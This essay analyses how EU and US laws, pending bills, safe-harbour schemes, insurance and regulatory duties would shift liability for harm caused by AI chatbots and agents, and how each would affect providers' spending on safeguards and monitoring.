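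The victim must still prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people have a right to expect given its reasonably foreseeable use. A provider can argue that nobody has a right to expect a chatbot to detect a convincing lie. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though this is hard to prove for jailbreaks that researchers have described for years.

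Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the directive requires the provider to disclose the evidence it holds, and if the provider doesn't, the court presumes a defect. But a provider that never kept logs has none to disclose, so the directive does little to reduce the incentive not to look for misuse. It does more to encourage hardening after release, because a manufacturer that still controls its software is liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety.

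In the earlier example, standard terms cut s from 0.5 to 0.24. A rule that voided those terms for individual users, but not in business contracts, would raise s to 0.40 and spending on hardening from $8.8 million to $13.9 million. The strongest argument for the directive is that individual users can't negotiate these terms. The main objection is that a provider may respond by raising prices or keeping useful features out of Europe, much as vendors do in August and Tunca's model of software liability.

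### What the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim, so a company that loses money when its chatbot misbehaves still depends on its contract. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property (unless the owner uses it only for work) and the loss of personal data files. Someone defrauded by an AI sales agent or defamed by a chatbot has to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made such fault-based claims easier, but abandoned it in 2025.

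Article 15 also protects only the injured person. It doesn't stop a provider from using an indemnity to recover the compensation from a business customer, and that recovery would weaken the provider's incentive to harden the model.

Providers may also argue that a chatbot's answer is information, which the directive's preamble says is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old rules, a reader was injured after following a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A victim of a chatbot can reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. No court has yet settled this question for AI.

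Member states have until December 9 to write the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected hardware and software. Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and most of the other duties start in December 2027. The act addresses attacks on a product, so it has little to do with users who ask a model for a poison, and it largely excludes services that run only on a provider's own computers. But if a manufacturer violated the act, that could help the legal claim of someone whose AI agent was hijacked, because the EU's Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory rule meant to prevent that kind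 of damage.

### American bills that would make providers pay

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, so it can still cite a user's misuse in its defence. The law will matter most for AI agents, which can cause harm that no one asked for.

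The *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would go much further by treating AI systems as products. In the announcement from his office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), Hawley compares AI with a toy car, whose maker parents can sue if a defect injures their child. Developers would be liable for careless design, and strictly liable for a defective system that is unreasonably dangerous when people use or misuse it "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". A provider could then blame misuse only if the provider could not reasonably have foreseen it.

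The bill also covers financial loss, damage to reputation and serious emotional distress, which the EU directive mostly leaves out. The bill would ban terms that waive a right or "unreasonably" limit liability, in contracts with businesses as well as consumers. The word "unreasonably" would cause litigation, because a cap of one year's fees may be reasonable in OpenAI's contract with a large bank but not in its contract with a shop that has three employees.

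Because almost every misuse of a general-purpose model is foreseeable in broad terms, the bill might lead developers to suppress useful answers to avoid claims. It limits this danger by requiring a defect. For claims of careless design, the victim must usually also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

Congress appears not to have passed the bill, and it will lapse in January 2027, when the new Congress convenes, unless both houses act first. Durbin is retiring, so someone else would have to lead a new attempt. Several other drafts point the same way:

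- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October.
- A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable, in civil and criminal law, for hacking by those agents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
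- The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft, would impose a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

Trahan's draft could affect safeguards against violence more than a ban on contract terms would, because the main difficulty for people outside the contract is proving duty and causation.

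### Penalties for unenforceable terms

A void clause can still influence people who believe it is enforceable. California has refused to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor since 1872, yet employers kept putting them in contracts and workers kept obeying them. Newman and Sawicki expect void clauses in AI terms to have the same effect. For example, a user who reads that he can recover at most $100 may never call a lawyer.

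Suppose the law voids the terms for individual users in the earlier example, but the wording still deters 40 percent of those with a good claim from pursuing it. The provider's share then rises to 0.32 instead of 0.40, and the provider spends $11.6 million on hardening instead of $13.9 million.

Newman and Sawicki suggest fines for companies that keep using void terms, or a presumption that such companies are liable. They would reserve the harshest treatment for contracts that combine several one-sided terms, because banning one clause achieves little if the others remain. For example, a user who wins the right to join a class action gains little if the contract still caps his damages. They have less faith in clearer notices or better consent forms, since hardly anyone reads the terms, and a formal consent procedure might make harsh terms easier to enforce.

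The AI LEAD Act already contains a version of this idea. It would let individuals and state attorneys general sue over a banned term, and let the US Attorney General seek civil penalties.

The main objection to fines is that they would unfairly punish companies for guessing wrong about which clauses are enforceable. Nobody knows, for example, whether California courts will enforce OpenAI's disclaimers against injured adults. A legislature could avoid this problem by listing the forbidden clauses, such as any limit on liability for physical injury to a consumer, so that only companies that ignored a clear rule would be fined.

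### Exemptions for certified developers

The policy analyst Dean Ball argues for a legal exemption in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards, and AI developers could choose to join one of these bodies. Each body would audit its members every year. A certified developer would be exempt from all tort claims over misuse by others, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

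Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. A victim of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and society deals with the fraud through other laws. He thinks intelligence has even more uses, so making developers liable for every foreseeable misuse would make them answerable for most of what people do. He also objects to letting juries with no technical expertise set the first safety standards, one unusual case at a time.

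The comparison is weak for a chatbot that supplies instructions, because a phone company doesn't write the fraudster's script. Ball's argument about cost is stronger. He cites estimates that only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85 percent in the US compensation programme for vaccine injuries. But that programme pays injured people from a tax on vaccines, and Ball's plan has no such fund. Gates would therefore lose his claim against a certified provider and get nothing in exchange, even though he never agreed to those terms.

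Competition between certifiers could also drive standards down. Ball responds that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company that certifier had approved. This gives companies a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but it might also make the commission reluctant to act, since revocation would also punish companies that had done nothing wrong.

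A certified provider would have little legal reason to exceed the standard. Suppose a new $1 million filter would prevent $3 million of harm. A provider that pays for 40 percent of the harm would avoid $1.2 million in liability by installing the filter, while an exempt provider would save nothing and could wait until its certifier asked for it. The exception for gross negligence could also discourage monitoring, because a company might lose its exemption if its staff flagged a dangerous user and it did nothing, but would probably keep it if it never looked. Certifiers could prevent this by requiring members to monitor use, which is one of the safeguards Ball lists.

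He also describes milder versions. The exemption could exclude disasters above a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage, or the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. Under a presumption, Gates could still sue.

California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan. In an early version, certification would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. It does not appear to have become law.

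### When a provider would accept the bargain

A conditional exemption works only if providers want it, and their existing contracts can make it unattractive. Suppose a law exempts a provider from all damages if it spends at least $23.0 million on hardening. The provider can then comply or pay its usual share of the harm, the same choice it had under the negligence standard in the earlier example. The table gives costs in millions of dollars and assumes that reputation plays no part.

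| The provider's terms | Share of harm (s) | Cost of complying | Lowest cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 23.0 | 26.1 | Comply |
| Void for individual users | 0.40 | 23.0 | 23.9 | Comply |
| Void, but 40% of users with claims don't sue | 0.32 | 23.0 | 21.6 | Refuse |
| Fully effective | 0.24 | 23.0 | 18.8 | Refuse |

With no contract terms protecting it, the provider accepts the safe harbour, and harm falls from $20 million to $10 million. Victims as a group are no worse off, because they bear half of the $20 million without the exemption and all of the $10 million with it. With fully effective terms, the provider already has most of the protection the safe harbour offers, so it refuses, and harm is $41.7 million. Blanket contract terms can therefore remove a provider's reason to accept a conditional safe harbour.

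Lawmakers could lower the requirement. A provider with fully effective terms would accept any requirement below about $18.8 million, but one near that limit would leave $15.3 million of harm. Lawmakers could instead void the terms of companies that stay outside the scheme, making certification the only route to protection. Even void terms can discourage claims, and the third row of the table shows that this can be enough to keep the provider out, which is a reason to add penalties.

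The provider is less likely to refuse if it also loses 26 cents in sales and goodwill for each dollar of harm. Complying then costs $25.6 million and refusing $26.1 million, so it narrowly accepts even with fully effective terms. Refusal is also less likely for misuse that hurts only third parties, because contracts do little to protect the provider from them. Its share would then be 0.475, and refusing would cost $25.6 million. The bargain could therefore improve safeguards against poisoning someone else but not those against self-harm.

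### Exemptions in return for paperwork

Some bills require much less than certification. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers when licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. PYMNTS reports that a developer would have to publish a model's key design specifications and a model card, which describes how the model performs. This information would help a doctor check an answer before acting on it. But her patient has no say in which system she uses, and the developer would have less reason to improve its accuracy. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill appears not to have passed and will lapse in January unless it does.

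Illinois's SB 3444 would have exempted developers of the most advanced models from liability for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion in property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). A developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

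OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026, saying the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The law professor Gabriel Weil told Munis that it offered near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. By mid-May OpenAI had disavowed the exemption and endorsed a stricter bill, SB 315, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). According to BillTrack50 (2026), SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22. It has not become law.

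Ramakrishnan's example of a $5 billion developer and a $200 billion catastrophe shows what such an exemption could do. The developer can lose only the $5 billion it owns, but a $10 million safety programme that halves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe is still worthwhile, because it saves the developer $50 million in expected losses. An exemption for publishing a protocol would remove that saving. A developer that considered only damages would then drop the programme, raising the expected harm to everyone else by $2 billion. In practice, its owners would have other reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

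### A presumption that the user is liable

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants courts to presume that users are liable for the outputs they prompt. A victim could overcome this presumption where the developer was clearly responsible, for instance because it designed a product to do wrong. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* discloses that the firm invests in AI start-ups through funds that last 10 to 20 years, and says the firm therefore wants a market that the public trusts. The firm also led a 2023 funding round for Character.AI, which Megan Garcia later sued over her son's death.

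Like Ramakrishnan, the firm worries that providers would suppress useful answers to avoid liability. Its best argument is that large companies can survive years of litigation, whereas a start-up may not have a single lawyer. A presumption would let judges dismiss weak claims early.

The presumption would also end some strong lawsuits. Gates can't know what OpenAI's tests showed until OpenAI hands over its documents, which normally happens after a judge has let the case proceed. Under the presumption, he might need those documents to persuade the judge to let it proceed. The EU directive addresses this problem by requiring disclosure once the claim is plausible.

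The guide also proposes that each defendant pay only in proportion to its fault. In the earlier example of a $2 million injury, where the user is 80 percent at fault and has no money, this would cut the provider's payment from $800,000 to $400,000, and the victim would receive $400,000 less.

One of its proposals would help with monitoring even if the others were not adopted. A developer that promptly reported failures to a federal agency would get legal protection for the report, as companies do under a US law on cyberattacks. That would reduce the penalty for finding problems without excusing the developer for the harm itself.

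### Compulsory insurance

Most countries make drivers insure themselves, because a driver can easily do more damage than he can pay for. The same reasoning fits small AI providers. Suppose one is worth $5 million and has a 4 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million injury claim. A $500,000 filter would halve the risk. Without insurance, the filter saves the provider only $100,000 in expected losses, because it can't lose more than $5 million. If the law makes it buy full cover at a fair price, the filter cuts its premium from $2 million to $1 million, so it buys the filter. (These figures are invented.)

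The result depends on whether the insurer can judge filters. If it charges everyone the same premium, the provider saves nothing by installing a filter and no longer has its own $5 million at stake. Insurers have little data on AI accidents so far, and some exclude them from coverage. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about American tort law left makers of vaccines and sports equipment unable to afford or even get insurance. If AI insurers reacted the same way, a law requiring insurance would force small providers to close.

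Carve-outs also weaken the incentive from insurance, because an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If the provider's terms blocked 60 percent of claims, the filter would lower the provider's premium by $400,000, which is less than the filter costs.

Ball suggests in Hyperdimensional that a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's may be a long-term solution for catastrophes. American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute to a shared fund. This gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. AI companies could do the same, but someone would first have to estimate the size and likelihood of the losses, and Ball says nobody has good models for that.

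### Safety duties that a regulator enforces

A regulator can require safeguards directly, and no contract with a user can waive the requirement. The law would protect even people who would never sue. It can also require companies to monitor for misuse, which would reduce the advantage they gain by not looking for it.

Illinois took this route on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The audits check whether a company follows its own safety plan, an improvement on laws that rely on the company's word. But like California's SB 53, the act focuses on catastrophic risks, so it would have done little for Gates.

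Federal plans are less settled. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in September senators were discussing a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the override were worded broadly enough to cover ordinary negligence claims under state law, the bill could reduce the share of harm that providers pay for more than any contract does, even though it is meant to make AI safer.

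Penalties must also be large enough to make providers comply. Suppose a regulator requires the provider in the earlier example to spend $23.0 million on hardening but doesn't exempt it from damages. With fully effective terms, complying costs the provider $25.4 million in total, compared with $18.8 million for ignoring the rule. The expected fine must exceed $6.7 million to make complying less expensive. If the regulator catches one offender in four, the fine itself must exceed about $27 million.

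The main objection is that regulators know less about the models than the companies do. A detailed rule about filters could be out of date within months, and a duty to act reasonably would stay vague until a court explained it.

### Small firms and open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can't watch how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards. Ball warns that liability for misuse of such models would come close to strict liability, because a victim could always argue that a more careful maker would have kept the model on its own computers.

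The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists and academics, but a company that publishes a model as part of its business may not qualify. A firm that substantially modifies a model outside the original maker's control and then markets it takes on the manufacturer's liability. This would apply to someone selling a version with the refusals removed.

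The AI LEAD Act takes a similar approach. A developer isn't strictly liable for harm that comes solely from a customer's substantial modification, but a change counts as one only if the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. People in the field expect users to strip out refusal training, so makers of open-weight models might be liable for harm from that change even though they can't prevent it.

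The table gives the probable effects of each option. They follow from the incentives described above, since most of the proposals have never operated.

| Option | Hardening | Monitoring | Small firms | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Void or penalise the terms | More, mainly against harm to users | More, if ignorance is no excuse | One large claim could ruin them | Makers face claims they can't limit after release |
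| Exempt certified developers | Up to the standard, then no further | Depends on what certifiers require | Audits cost them proportionately more | Need a separate standard |
| Exempt developers that publish documents | Less | Less | Cheap to qualify | Easy to qualify |
| Presume that the user is liable | Less | Less, except where reporting earns protection | Fewer and shorter lawsuits | Benefit most |
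| Compulsory insurance | More, if premiums reflect safeguards | More, if insurers ask for it | Premiums may shut them out | Very hard to price |
| Safety duties | More, for the risks the law covers | The law can require it | Current state laws target large developers | Only tests before release are practical |
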